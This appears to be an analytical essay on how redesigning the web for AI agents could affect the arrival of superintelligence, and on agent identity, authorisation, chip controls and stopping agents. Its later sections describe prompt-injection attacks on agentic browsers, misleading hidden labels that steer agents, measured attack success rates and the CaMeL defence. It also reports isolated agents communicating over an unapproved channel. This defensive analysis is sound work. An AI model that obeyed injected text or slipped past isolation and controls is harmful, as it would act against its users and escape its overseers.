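Faster research inside a lab would bring broad superintelligence only if the lab can teach a model most of what it needs to know. Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that labs can't do this, because models get good at what they practise and most real tasks are missing from the labs' data. He accepts, however, that AI may automate AI research.

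The opposing view appears in AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, published with several co-authors in 2025. In it, automated coding speeds up AI research at one leading company, and the resulting models help design better ones. Within about a year, the models outperform the best people at every cognitive task. Much of this progress happens inside data centres, and the decisive steps would not depend on agent-ready hotels and shops.

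Reed's case starts from the difference between describing a task and doing it. Programmers produce text, so a model that reads code is reading the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has advice and commentary rather than the work. His example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of published strategy, which Claude can discuss well but doesn't play very well. Learning more from each example won't help much if the relevant examples don't exist.

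Labs could simulate the missing tasks, but then they need a way to tell whether a model is improving. Reed points out that maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. An isolated lab could keep raising such scores while its models improved much less at useful work. Goodhart's law describes this danger: a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed also argues that some facts don't exist until people act. A simulator can't determine whether customers will want a new product, because many of them have never had to decide.

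Agent-facing interfaces could supply the missing training data. Reed lists "giving everything an API" as one way to turn more of the world into something a model can practise on. When an agent books a hotel by calling functions, the service records the request, the action and the result in a form that a lab could use for training. A later cancellation or complaint would add further feedback. A recording of clicks contains some of this information, but someone has to work out what each click was for.

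Redesign could also make practice environments faster to build. Reed reports that Mechanize, a company that builds them, describes each as about a week's work for one engineer to correct one observed failure. At that rate, a thousand would take one engineer about 20 years. A service with documented functions and database branches that an agent can undo is already close to a practice environment, so adapting it should take much less than a week.

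This argument has weaknesses. A function returns only the data the service has, so it can show whether a booking went through but not whether the guest enjoyed the stay. The service's owner may also refuse to share its records, and Reed expects companies with valuable data to gain bargaining power over AI labs. Redesign would make the data cleaner and cheaper, but agents can also gather experience and learn by using ordinary screens, which Reed names as another path.

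A lab might avoid the problem by inventing a model that learns new tasks very quickly after its release. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a model without testing it on varied real problems. This is his weakest reply, because a lab can test how quickly a model learns unfamiliar games, languages and programs without selling it. Success on those tests would still not prove that the model could soon manage a large company.

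Cunningham and colleagues formalise the disagreement. They separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into AI research, so progress can accelerate in code and mathematics while other skills lag. They think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration across all skills. Some narrow discoveries, such as a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, could also improve broad capabilities. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that better data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most software progress, which would support Reed's view.

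Customers also pay to use agents, and AI companies spend the money on more chips, which help produce better models. If agent-ready services make agents more useful, they strengthen this loop. But Cunningham and colleagues note that investors still provide most of the money that labs spend, so investors' expectations can matter more than this year's sales.

### Collective systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that superintelligence could take the form of many AI services rather than a single system that a lab trains. Each service would do a limited job, such as translating a text or designing a part, and some would develop new services. Together they could do anything a single superintelligent agent could, without any of them needing broad goals of its own.

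*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, develops the related possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear in a group of language-model agents with different skills and tools. AGI here means AI that can do most of what people can. An agent that can't analyse a company's accounts could pass the job to one that can, so the group could be generally capable before any single model was.

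Shared interfaces matter a great deal in both accounts, because services have to find and call each other and interpret each other's data. But the general-purpose language models released since 2019 weaken Drexler's argument. If one model can translate, program and design parts, a developer has less reason to assemble many specialists. Connecting agents also doesn't automatically make them more capable.

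In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five identical agents three coding projects, each with 20 parts. When the researchers assigned the parts in advance, the median run was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents divided the work themselves, the median run was 0.88 times as fast. These agents overwrote each other's files, started parts before the earlier parts they depended on were ready, and spent whole rounds talking without finishing anything. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

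The one advantage of self-organised teams was that a free agent could take over from a slow one. But larger teams sent more messages and used more tokens without a matching gain in speed. Even when work was assigned in advance, Amdahl's law limited the speedup on projects whose parts depended on each other. On these projects, preassigned teams used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent but were only 1.13 times as fast.

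### The Navier–Stokes swarm

A few months later, OpenAI used a far larger group of agents on a far harder problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for decades mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could develop a singularity, a point where the solution stops behaving smoothly. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that it can. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked on the problem and that solving it cost "millions of dollars".

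According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, staff heard rumours on Tuesday, September 1, that two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set that includes Navier–Stokes, had been solved, and they set the model to work on the others. The agents produced the proof on Saturday, about 88 hours after the first agent started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and verify it.

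These dates show that the swarm needed little special preparation. It finished on Saturday after 88 hours, so the first agents must have started by about Wednesday morning. OpenAI therefore had at most about a day to build anything for the project, although it could use its existing software for running agents and passing messages.

The agents also seem to have worked mostly by themselves. While working on Navier–Stokes, they wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent about 2.7 million messages, or roughly one message for every 48,000 tokens. If 10,000 agents had each sent one message to every other agent, they would have sent about 100 million. One message may have reached many readers, so this comparison is only a rough guide to how closely the agents cooperated.

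Running so many agents saved time. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would need about 41 years to write 130 billion tokens, and about five months at 10,000 a second, the lower of Dally's targets. But nobody knows how many of those tokens the proof required. Many agents may have repeated each other's work, or most of the tokens may have gone to failed attempts.

The swarm's success is consistent with the findings of Mieczkowski and colleagues. Their agents had to fit 20 pieces of code together, while mathematicians need only one correct proof, and one agent's failed attempt doesn't damage another's. OpenAI's model was also much more capable than those in the study. And mathematics hardly depends on K in the research formula, because agents can reason about a proof and check it without training a model or running a laboratory. A swarm designing drugs would still have to wait for experiments.

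The case is therefore strong evidence that large groups of agents can surpass what people have achieved, but weak evidence that the rest of the internet must change first. One company ran copies of its own model on its own computers, so the copies didn't need to find each other through a public registry, agree on a price or prove who owned them. A collective system of agents from thousands of companies would need to do all three, so redesign could matter more there.

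It would also need trust between the parties. Axios writes that the dispute over credit that followed OpenAI's announcement raised the question of whether researchers can safely use the labs' tools for unpublished work. Researchers who decide they can't will keep their best problems away from these systems, which would hold back both collective science and learning from use.

### Overhang and "unhobbling"

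Connecting agents that already exist is one way to get more from them without training a better model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, called such gains "unhobbling" in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that simple obstacles keep models from using abilities they already have. He reported that GPT-4's score on one set of agent tasks rose from 5 percent in its raw form to nearly 40 percent with further training, tools and a better harness.

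Obstacles like these can create an overhang. Suppose model ability doubles every year, but old interfaces limit agents to using two units of it.

| Year | Model ability | Usable, with gradual redesign | Usable, if redesign waits until year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Both paths reach a usable ability of 16 in the fourth year. Usable ability never more than doubles in a year with gradual redesign, while with delayed redesign it appears to stand still for two years and then jumps eightfold. People who judged AI by what it had done so far would be badly prepared for that jump.

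Companies need time and effort to build systems around a limited model. Aschenbrenner thought AI workers that could join a company like a new remote employee might arrive before most companies had finished adapting to earlier models. Much of AI's economic value would then appear at once.

Forethought describes a similar possibility inside AI labs. If a lab suddenly gained millions of AI systems that could do research, its progress might speed up very little at first, because it had organised its work around scarce researchers and plentiful computing. Progress could speed up more once the lab reorganised. People might take years to reorganise it, but Forethought suggests that fast AI systems might need only days or weeks.

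The case for redesigning early is that it uses up the overhang in small steps, so people see each new ability while it is still limited. Sam Altman of OpenAI similarly argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that developing AGI sooner could make its later progress more gradual, because fewer unused chips would be available.

But the table leaves out any effect of gradual redesign on model ability. If early use provides money and training data, ability grows faster, and the fourth year might bring 20 units instead of 16. People would then get smaller surprises but also less time before superintelligence. Whether that makes the world safer depends on what they do with the early warnings.

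The size of the overhang is also in doubt. Aschenbrenner expected models to learn to use a computer much as a person does, which would remove the obstacle without redesigning websites. This has largely happened. The best models now do almost as well on office tasks through a browser as with code tools, so the interface limits their ability very little on that kind of work, although it still raises the cost.

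A sudden release also requires the complement to arrive suddenly. Thousands of site owners are adding agent-facing interfaces at different times, and many others aren't adding them at all, so a single jump across the web is unlikely. A jump is more plausible where one company controls everything that has to change, as when a lab installs a new research system for all its agents in a day.

Even then, the acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe temporary "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of a process until another part limits the whole. Releasing an overhang works the same way, because once agents can use all of a model's ability, further gains depend on improving the model or removing another obstacle.

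### Date, abruptness and form

Redesigning computing infrastructure could bring superintelligence sooner, make its arrival more sudden or more gradual, or change what kind of system it is. The four routes have different effects.

| Route | Date | Abruptness | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Sooner, mainly through chips and tools for experiments | More sudden if K keeps rising with AI ability | Little change |
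| Learning from use | Sooner for broad abilities, if labs need real-world data | More gradual if progress depends on deployment | Broader skills |
| Collective systems | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly many agents from many owners |
| Overhang | Little direct change | More gradual if redesign comes early, more sudden if it comes late | Little change |

The redesign would most plausibly bring superintelligence sooner by speeding up AI research, because labs own their research tools, have a strong reason to improve them and don't have to persuade anyone else. The size of this effect is unknown, since it depends on r and on how much experiment time the tools now waste. Agent-ready websites and shops play almost no part in AI research, so rebuilding the public web will hardly change the date if a lab can reach superintelligence largely inside its own data centres.

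If Reed is right, the public web matters much more. Models would gain broad abilities through years of deployment, and better interfaces would shorten that time. Progress would also be easier to see, because models would be practising in ordinary businesses. The evidence so far fits a mixed outcome, with rapid progress in mathematics and code inside labs and slower progress in skills that depend on customers, institutions or physical experiments.

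The redesign affects collective systems mainly by changing the form they take. A lab can already assemble thousands of copies of one model, as OpenAI did, and gains little from public standards in doing so. Shared interfaces would make it easier for agents with different owners, data and tools to combine. Such a system might have no single developer who could inspect it or switch it off.

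## Identifying, authorising and stopping AI agents

No single developer can control a system whose agents have many different owners, so control has to come from elsewhere. The hopeful version of Premise 5, on controllability, is that websites, payment systems and chips can enforce limits that still work when a model makes a mistake or an attacker tricks it.

### Controls outside the model

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) catalogues a broad range of such controls. It defines "agent infrastructure" as shared systems and protocols, outside the agents themselves, that shape how agents interact with the world. The paper compares training a model to behave well with training drivers, and agent infrastructure with traffic lights and speed cameras. Agent infrastructure has three functions: attributing actions, shaping interactions, and detecting and remedying harm.

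Identity binding confirms who a person or company is and links that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a registry links a licence plate to a driver. This helps with attribution, because an agent isn't a legal person and a shop can't sue it. The link can apply to a single running copy of an agent, since one copy of a model may be working for an honest traveller and another for a fraudster. A trusted intermediary could withhold the user's name from the shop and release it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

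An agent channel is a separate way for AI agents to use a service, such as a dedicated API or block of network addresses, that keeps their traffic apart from people's. If malicious text starts spreading from agent to agent, the service can close the channel and leave its ordinary pages open. To attract agents to the channel, the service could let them make more requests there than on the ordinary pages.

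Rollbacks undo an agent's action to remedy harm, as a bank does when it cancels a fraudulent payment. The database branches described earlier make some mistakes easy to undo, but no rollback can reverse an injury. Merchants may also resist rollbacks, because they can't predict how many orders will be cancelled. And if undoing a mistake costs developers and users nothing, they have less reason to prevent it. Chan and colleagues suggest offering rollbacks as a kind of insurance, with users paying a premium or part of each loss.

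Some of these mechanisms need far more cooperation than others. An agent's ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas a company can make its own agents' work reversible without anyone else's cooperation. The paper lists proposals but does not test them.

### One delegated purchase

Suppose the traveller wants the agent to pay for the flight to Ibiza. The simplest way is to put a card number in the prompt and ask the agent to stay within a budget. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) advises against this because the model may not reliably follow the instruction, and a prompt injection could override it.

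Their alternative extends two protocols that many sites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to an account at another, as when a calendar app reads an itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the person is. With their extensions, the purchase could go like this:

1. The traveller grants limited authority. After logging in to an identity provider, such as Google, the traveller registers the agent there and states the limits in ordinary language: one refundable ticket to Ibiza on 4 June, for at most £200, from one named site, by six o'clock this evening. A model turns these into a structured rule that ordinary software can enforce, and the traveller approves it.
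2. The agent presents its credentials. It sends the site three tokens, which are small pieces of signed data. One identifies the traveller and another identifies the agent. The third, a delegation token signed by the traveller, connects them and lists the limits. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the agent changed £200 to £2,000, the check would fail.
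3. The site checks the signatures, the expiry time and whether the request fits the limits. It charges a card that it already stores, so the agent never handles the number. If the agent asks for a £240 fare, the site refuses.
4. The site logs the purchase, along with the agent's ID and the authority it used. The delegation token can include an address for such records.
5. The authority ends at six o'clock, or earlier if the traveller revokes it. For early revocation, the token gives an address where the site can ask whether it is still valid.

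*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) includes a sample credential for an email assistant. It names the model, its provider, the user who delegated the work and the purpose, and it lasts 24 hours. It allows the assistant to read and draft emails and view the calendar. It doesn't include permission to send emails, so a mail service that checked it would refuse to send any for the assistant.

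South and colleagues recommend basing an agent's limits on resources, such as accounts, files and web addresses, because ordinary software can list these and block access to them. It can't reliably decide whether an action counts as "planning a nice holiday". Limits on resources apply even if someone tricks the model, but the agent could still make bad choices within them, such as buying the worst ticket under £200.

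Someone also has to track purchases across sites. If the traveller hadn't named a site, three sites could each have approved a £200 ticket without knowing about the others. The card issuer could prevent this, because it sees every payment. Revocation can also take effect late. A site that checks a token's status once an hour might still sell a ticket almost an hour after the traveller withdrew permission. Revocation doesn't undo an earlier purchase either, although here the traveller could use the refund.

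The model could also translate the limits wrongly. A short rule is easy to check, but people may miss a subtle error in a long one. South and colleagues leave testing the translation to future work.

### When one agent hires another

Giving one agent a credential for one site is relatively easy. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to give consent and that authority passes only once, from one client to one service. But agents often act long after the person has left, and they call several services in a row.

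Suppose the traveller's agent hands the hotel booking to another company's agent, which uses a third agent to pay. The hotel needs to know that every handover was valid and that no agent passed on more authority than it had. With unmodified OAuth, developers tend to let each agent reuse the traveller's own token or give it a long-lasting key with broad powers. Reusing the token makes every agent look like the traveller, so the hotel can't tell from its log which agent acted. In April 2026 the survey found no widely deployed token format that could prove the whole chain of handovers.

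South and colleagues suggest that when one agent asks another to do something, the second agent should restate the limits of its authority in structured form before it starts. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies that it understands its authority as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the user or the first agent approves this. The exchange leaves a record that people can audit. The IETF draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (May 2026) would extend such records to every step from the user's intent to the final action.

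### Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, addresses a narrower problem: it would let websites recognise an honest operator's agents. Many bots now identify themselves by a name in each request or by their network address. Anyone can copy a name, and it may be hard to tell from a cloud company's address which customer is using it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes identifying bots by a signature instead. The September draft belongs to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

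The operator publishes its public keys at a web address. Each signed request from its agents includes that address, a signature and an expiry time. The website fetches the keys, checks the signature and can then recognise the same operator on later visits. The website and the operator don't need any earlier agreement.

A valid signature proves only that someone with a key from that address signed the request. According to the draft, it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The travel site could learn which operator's software was calling, but not whether the traveller had set a £200 limit. An operator with a bad reputation can also start again at a new address. The draft is designed to help honest operators who want websites to recognise them, not to prevent this.

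The draft has no revocation mechanism. If a thief steals a key, the operator can remove it from the published list, but websites may keep accepting it until their saved copies of the list expire, which could take a day in the draft's example. A thief who captures only a signed request can also reuse its signature. The minimum signature covers the website's name but not the page or the action, so it would work for other requests to that site until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours, and operators can set a shorter limit or sign more of the request.

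### Standards work in 2026

The main US body for this work is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). In the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked how organisations should identify agents and how to issue and revoke keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

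NIST holds that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system operating it. In October it published a set of principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). But its cybersecurity centre was still at an early stage in mid-November. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* invites comments on the scope and value of a possible project, which does not yet have a draft description. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page uses as a name for AI in general.)

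International work is spread across many organisations. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, lists several others, including ISO, IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union's standards arm, but finds less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect. Work on audit trails has moved slowly. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF in May for a session on the subject. The request was marked as declined in July, but a session did take place at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, as Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

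Agreed standards also take time to reach ordinary systems. In a reply to NIST in March, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, warned that agents need finer control than most deployed identity systems provide. A company could support the single-site flight purchase with modest extensions to existing protocols. Methods for proving authority across a chain of agents, and for combining logs from several companies, are still mostly proposals.

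### Control through chips

Credentials need the cooperation of very many websites. Hardware controls involve fewer organisations, because the largest models need many advanced chips, which come from a small number of suppliers. Governments and companies can try to control who gets the chips, where they are used and what software they run.

Controls on who gets chips have the most legal force. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China, although it has revised the rules several times. These rules affect who can train or run large models, but not what a particular agent does. South and colleagues also cite proposals for cloud companies to check their customers' identities, as banks do, which would cover people who rent chips instead of buying them.

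To check where a chip runs, a trusted server can send it a message and time the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply but can't make it faster than light allows. The test fails if someone copies the chip's secret key to another machine. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed location checks on exported chips. That December, Nvidia said it had developed location software that customers could choose to install.

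Attestation lets a remote customer check some of the software a chip has loaded. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of that software as it loads, then signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer can compare the fingerprint with the expected value. Nvidia has offered a form of attestation since its H100 generation of data-centre GPUs, mainly to protect customers' data. Attestation could show that a machine had loaded an approved monitoring program, but not that the program would recognise a harmful action.

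Nvidia also sells controls designed for agents. Its Open Agent Safety Platform combines software limits on an agent's identity, authority and access with optional hardware monitoring (Jadhav, 2026, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*). The monitoring helps a company supervise its own agents but doesn't restrain an operator who leaves it off. Nvidia has opposed building remote "kill switches" into its chips, arguing that attackers could use them too.

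### Stopping an agent

People can stop an agent at several points, but some of its activity may continue.

| Who acts | What they can do | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| User | Revoke the agent's credentials | Work that needs no credentials |
| Website | Block the operator's key or close the agent channel | Activity on other websites |
| Model provider | Refuse requests from the account | The same harness with another model |
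| Data-centre operator | Shut down the machines | Copies on other machines |

Stopping a dangerous agent may therefore take several organisations, and they need a shared identifier to know they are dealing with the same agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that an ID could also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates, so that stopping one doesn't leave the others running.

No model provider or data centre can cut off an agent that runs a downloaded model on its owner's computer. Chan and colleagues point out that no intermediary can monitor it either. They propose that the people and agents who deal with it report incidents, although attackers could flood the reporting system with false reports.

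### Agents that don't identify themselves

An agent can avoid many of these controls by using the web as a person would. In 2025 Chan and colleagues warned that services might have limited time to draw agents into separate channels, because agents could soon learn to use human interfaces. The best models now use these interfaces well, and DataDome's figures suggest that most agents already don't identify themselves properly. A website can't simply treat unsigned requests as suspect, because most requests on the web have no signature. Meunier and Major say a website can't infer anything about the sender from a missing signature.

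Websites arguably need identification mainly where an agent could do harm. A site can let anyone read a timetable but require a credential before it takes a payment or deletes an account. This fails if the agent can pass for its user. An agent in the user's logged-in browser already has the user's access, so the site has to ask for something the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint on the user's phone. The user then has to be available for every important action, so the agent saves them less time.

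### Services that don't check

The limits set in an AI agent's credential work only when the services it uses check them. South and colleagues call the reliability of these third-party services a critical point of failure. Partial adoption is more useful against mistakes than against crime, because each site that checks gives honest users some protection, while a fraudster can look for a site that doesn't check.

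Internet routing shows how long such a gap can last. Networks use a protocol called BGP to announce which addresses they can reach, and its original design has no way to verify these announcements. Chan and colleagues recall that in 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube at home and accidentally brought it down worldwide. A version of BGP that verifies announcements exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it.

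Users can rely less on other companies' checks by keeping powerful credentials away from the agent. *AI Identity* describes vaults that hold the real keys and give the agent only a reference to them. A vault could refuse to use a key for a request outside the user's limits, even if the website would have accepted it. But a vault covers only requests that go through it, and agents may use channels that no control was designed to cover. In its investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated over an unapproved channel.

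### What identity systems reveal

Better identification of agents can expose the people they serve. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. That request reveals much more than an ordinary record of visits to airline sites would. If several services see the same identifier, they can combine what they know about that person. An identity provider may be able to do this alone, because it handles the logins at every site. Chan and colleagues add that losing anonymity can discourage whistleblowing and put people in danger.

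Several designs reduce the exposure. Meunier and Major recommend that a signing key represent a company or a type of bot, never an individual. South and colleagues suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for the same user, or using credentials that reveal only the facts a service needs. A travel site could then confirm that someone had authorised £200 without learning who.

These protections make tracing harder. If two shops know an agent's user by different pseudonyms, they can't combine their records to build a profile, but they also can't tell that the same user has cheated them both. An intermediary could keep a record of which pseudonyms belong to the same user and release it after a serious incident. Users would have to trust the intermediary, and lawmakers would have to decide who could demand the record.

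### A few gatekeepers

Controls on agents could also concentrate power. Chan and colleagues warn that a dominant company could benefit from refusing to recognise its competitors' IDs. They compare this with restaurant reviews, since a restaurant can't move its Yelp profile to Google. Employees of Cloudflare and Google wrote the Web Bot Auth draft, and both companies have a commercial stake in how websites treat agents. If most websites accepted only agents that such companies had approved, a new developer would need a competitor's permission to do business.

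The protocol doesn't require this. Any operator can publish keys at its own address, and Meunier and Major designed the protocol to work without prior agreements. Governments could also require large companies to recognise each other's credentials, as the European Union's Digital Markets Act requires some messaging services to work together. But each website can still choose to accept only a short list of operators, and a busy site owner may find it easiest to use the list that comes with their security software.

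A short list has a safety benefit, because a few large companies could block a dangerous agent across much of the web within minutes. They could block a harmless competitor just as quickly, so operators would need a way to appeal.

The companies that approve agents may also do it badly. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices but often didn't make the checks it claimed to. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Untrustworthy operators have the most to gain from a certificate, so a careless certifier of agents could attract the operators that websites most need to keep out.

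## Whether people can still see and check what agents do

An agent can have a valid credential, stay within its limits and leave a complete log, and still do something its user would have stopped if they had noticed. Legibility here means a person's ability to inspect what an agent read, did and caused, in time to act on it. A log entry showing that the agent called book_flight for one passenger covers only what the agent did. Before the refund period ends, the traveller also needs to know which description of the fare the agent relied on and what the booking costs to cancel.

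In the worrying version of Premise 5, redesign makes it harder for people to see and check what agents do. Agents would work through descriptions and functions that people never see, too fast for anyone to follow, on services that might eventually drop the pages made for people.

### When two interfaces disagree

A service's web page and its functions for agents are often separate pieces of code, so they can give different information. Suppose an airline starts charging £25 for cabin bags. Its developers add the charge to the booking page but forget to update the function, which still returns a fare of £180. The traveller sees £205, while the agent compares airlines using £180. A dishonest seller could also do this deliberately, by calling a ticket refundable in the text for agents and non-refundable in the terms for people.

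Vague wording can have the same effect. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a shopping function called finalizeCart, which could mean reviewing the cart or completing the purchase. If the user only wanted to review the cart and the agent buys the items, it is unclear whether the agent or the shop is at fault.

The team behind WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, objects to WebMCP partly for this reason. In a response quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, the team points out that an agent would still choose functions by their names and descriptions, and that the specification itself offers "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior." The team would rather improve the page's own code, so that people, assistive technology and agents all use the same description.

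The W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposed web features, raises similar concerns in *Incubation* (2026). A comment there from 26 October, which is not the group's final position, warns that people and screen readers might be unable to reach the description that agents use, and that users might have to ask the agent to find out which functions exist. Chrome for Developers, by contrast, promises that functions run visibly on the page. Both can be right, because a person may see a new item appear in the cart without seeing the description and inputs that led to it.

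Owners can limit divergence by building both interfaces from one source. The form-based version of WebMCP would do this, because it attaches the agent's function to the form that a person fills in. Some TAG members want that version fully worked out before the script-based one ships. But developers prefer scripts. In August, Dominic Farolino of Google told the group that sites in Chrome's trial had registered script-based functions about 172 million times and form-based ones about 20,000 times. A page can register its functions every time it loads, so a few busy online shops could account for much of the difference. Farolino also said many tasks, such as filtering a page or editing a picture, don't fit a form.

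### Misleading labels

Existing pages can also give people and agents different information. In one test, Zecchini, who directs research at the web consultancy MERJ, gave two buttons misleading ARIA labels. These labels are text in a page's code that screen readers read aloud. They appear in the accessibility tree but not on the screen. When asked to save a document, one agent clicked Cancel first in all 25 runs.

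This shows that an agent can consistently follow a hidden label that contradicts the visible button, but not how often labels mislead agents by accident. A different model might rely more on the picture. The count covers only the first click, so the agent may have saved the document later in some runs.

The site's owner would probably never hear about such a failure, because an agent usually gives up without reporting the cause, while a person who can't save a document may complain. Zecchini adds that an agent retrying a form eleven times can look like one unusually persistent customer in the site's statistics.

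Owners who know that agents read these labels may start using them to give agents instructions. Accessibility.build's *W3C’s AI Era Paper* (2026) warns that a screen reader will then read those instructions aloud to a blind visitor. Le Hegaret's paper asks the W3C's ARIA group to draft guidance against this practice. The paper's general rule is that a person's needs should take priority when they conflict with an agent's.

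Redesign therefore makes divergence more likely, because owners must keep each extra description accurate, but it doesn't itself cause divergence. It could reduce divergence where owners generate both interfaces from the same source or regularly test whether the two give the same answers.

### Prompt injection and the separation of sites

A prompt injection is text in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It can change what the agent is trying to do, whereas a misleading label gives the agent false information about a service. Models are vulnerable because they receive instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. In guidance from June, Chrome for Developers (2026) concludes that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself, and recommends several layers of defence.

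Prompt injection weakens one of the main protections in a browser, the same-origin policy. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) explains that this policy prevents a malicious site in one tab from reading or changing a bank's page in another. The policy restricts the code on each site, but not the user, who can read a balance in one tab and type it into the other. An agent with the user's access can do the same. A malicious page that influences the agent may therefore obtain information that the page's own code cannot reach.

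This is why Le Hegaret says prompt injection undermines the separation of sites. The paper compares it with cross-site scripting, an older attack in which someone gets their own code to run on a trusted site, though prompt injection may not require any code.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. In several of them, the separation between websites was only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They completed an attack on OpenAI's Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also met the conditions for such an attack, provided an injection succeeded. Brave, Edge and Firefox were safer at the time, but their agents could do less.

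### How often injections succeed

Measured success rates for attacks on agents vary widely. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, attacks compromised the agent in 19.6 percent of runs on average. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent by model. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and met set criteria for concealing it, so successful attacks also made it harder for people to see what the agent had done.

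Whether an injection succeeds also depends on how it reaches the agent. *LivePI* (2026) found that injections by email succeeded 2 to 20 percent of the time, while injections through group chats worked on every model tested.

Newer models aren't reliably safer. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3 percent of runs and against GPT-5.4 in 12.6 percent, but against the small GPT-5-Nano in only 8.4 percent. In the competition, too, a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability.

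Some strong models resist standard attacks well. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks on each of five models working in teams of agents. None succeeded against GPT-5.5, while 1.5 percent succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and 36.1 percent against GPT-4.1. The researchers caution that attackers who adapt to a model have had some success against every leading model tested.

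Even a low success rate is a problem, because attackers can try repeatedly. At 0.5 percent per attempt, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, limits what a successful injection can do. Suppose the traveller asks an agent to email a colleague the cancellation terms from a hotel's website. CaMeL divides the work:

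1. A planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but none of the material those tools return. It writes a short program that fetches the hotel's page, extracts the terms and emails them to the colleague.
2. A separate reading model, which has no tools, extracts the terms from the page.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. It can also enforce rules, such as which people may receive private information.

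A malicious instruction on the hotel's page may cause the reading model to return false terms, but it can't make the agent email someone else, because the program contains no such step.

The disadvantage is that the planning model has to fix its plan before it has read anything. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL to every agent in a team and tested the teams on 112 professional tasks. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. On a separate set of attacks, the average success rate fell from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. The remaining attacks succeeded when one agent put untrusted text into its instructions to another. Sending such text through its own channel stopped them all but lowered task completion by about three more points.

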